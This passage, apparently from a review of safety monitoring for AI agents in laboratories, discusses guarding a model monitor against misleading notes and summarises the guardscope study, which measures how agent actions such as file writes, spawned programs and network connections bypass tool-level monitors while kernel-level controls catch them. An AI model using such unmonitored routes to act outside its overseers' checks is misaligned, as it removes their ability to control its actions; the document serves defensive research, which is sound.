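- It can use measured values instead of free text where both are available.
- It can ignore a note that has no date or author, or ask a person to confirm it.
- It can receive text from files and labels in a separate part of its input, with instructions to treat that text only as evidence.

The last measure is the weakest, because a model can still follow text that it was told not to obey. Restricting what the monitor can do is a stronger protection. Zhou and Lin's second check can only withdraw approvals that the first panel granted, so it cannot let more false claims through. A laboratory can apply the same principle by letting a language model block commands but not change fixed limits. A misleading note could then cause a missed fault or a needless stop, but it could not raise a heater's maximum temperature.

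### Actions that no control inspects

A monitor that sits between an agent and its official tools may miss everything the agent does without those tools. An agent that runs on a computer can usually act in other ways, and it may be able to write files, start other programs or open network connections.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure such gaps. It lists 15 kinds of route by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer, and eight arrangements of controls. One arrangement has no controls. The others place controls in front of the agent's tools, inside the software that runs the agent, or in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, networks and devices.

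The method has two stages. First, an analysis of a control's source code predicts which of the 15 routes it can check. Then the researchers run a fixed set of 15 actions and compare the control's own log with an independent record from the kernel. Each action falls into one of three groups:

- **Checked:** the action passed through the control, which could allow or deny it.
- **Prevented:** something else blocked the action, such as a network restriction.
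- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without any check.

These runs don't use a language model. The software replays the same actions each time, so differences in the results come from the controls and not from changes in an agent's choices.

The analysis predicts that 5 of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement except control in the kernel. Combining a monitor in front of the tools with another inside the agent's software would still miss actions on these routes, because those actions pass through neither monitor. In the test of such a combination, the monitors checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

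ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of the eight actions that the combination had missed and denied one of them, but it checked none of the seven tool calls. If the results simply added up, both kinds of control together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test them together.

The kernel record can show that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but not which tool the agent was using or why. A kernel-level monitor in a laboratory could therefore detect an unexpected connection to a pump, but would have trouble judging whether the pump's flow rate was safe for the reaction. The record also includes activity from unrelated programs on the same computer.

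The tests covered only 4 of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The list of routes may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models. None of the tests involved laboratory equipment. *guardscope* measures only whether a control receives an action, not whether its verdict is right.

A laboratory can make a similar comparison between the monitor's record and those of its own instruments. Each pump, heater and robot arm keeps, or could keep, a record of the commands it has carried out. If a command appears in the device's record but not in the monitor's, it came by a route that the monitor does not cover, such as a person at the front panel or an old scheduled program. The laboratory can then decide whether to close that route or monitor it.

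Before every run, Toyoda and colleagues also send one action that the control must refuse, and they start only after the refusal appears in the log. This precaution would be easy to copy in a laboratory, where the test action could be a request to set an empty, unplugged heater above its limit. If the request goes through or the log shows nothing, the monitor is not working, and the experiment should not start yet.
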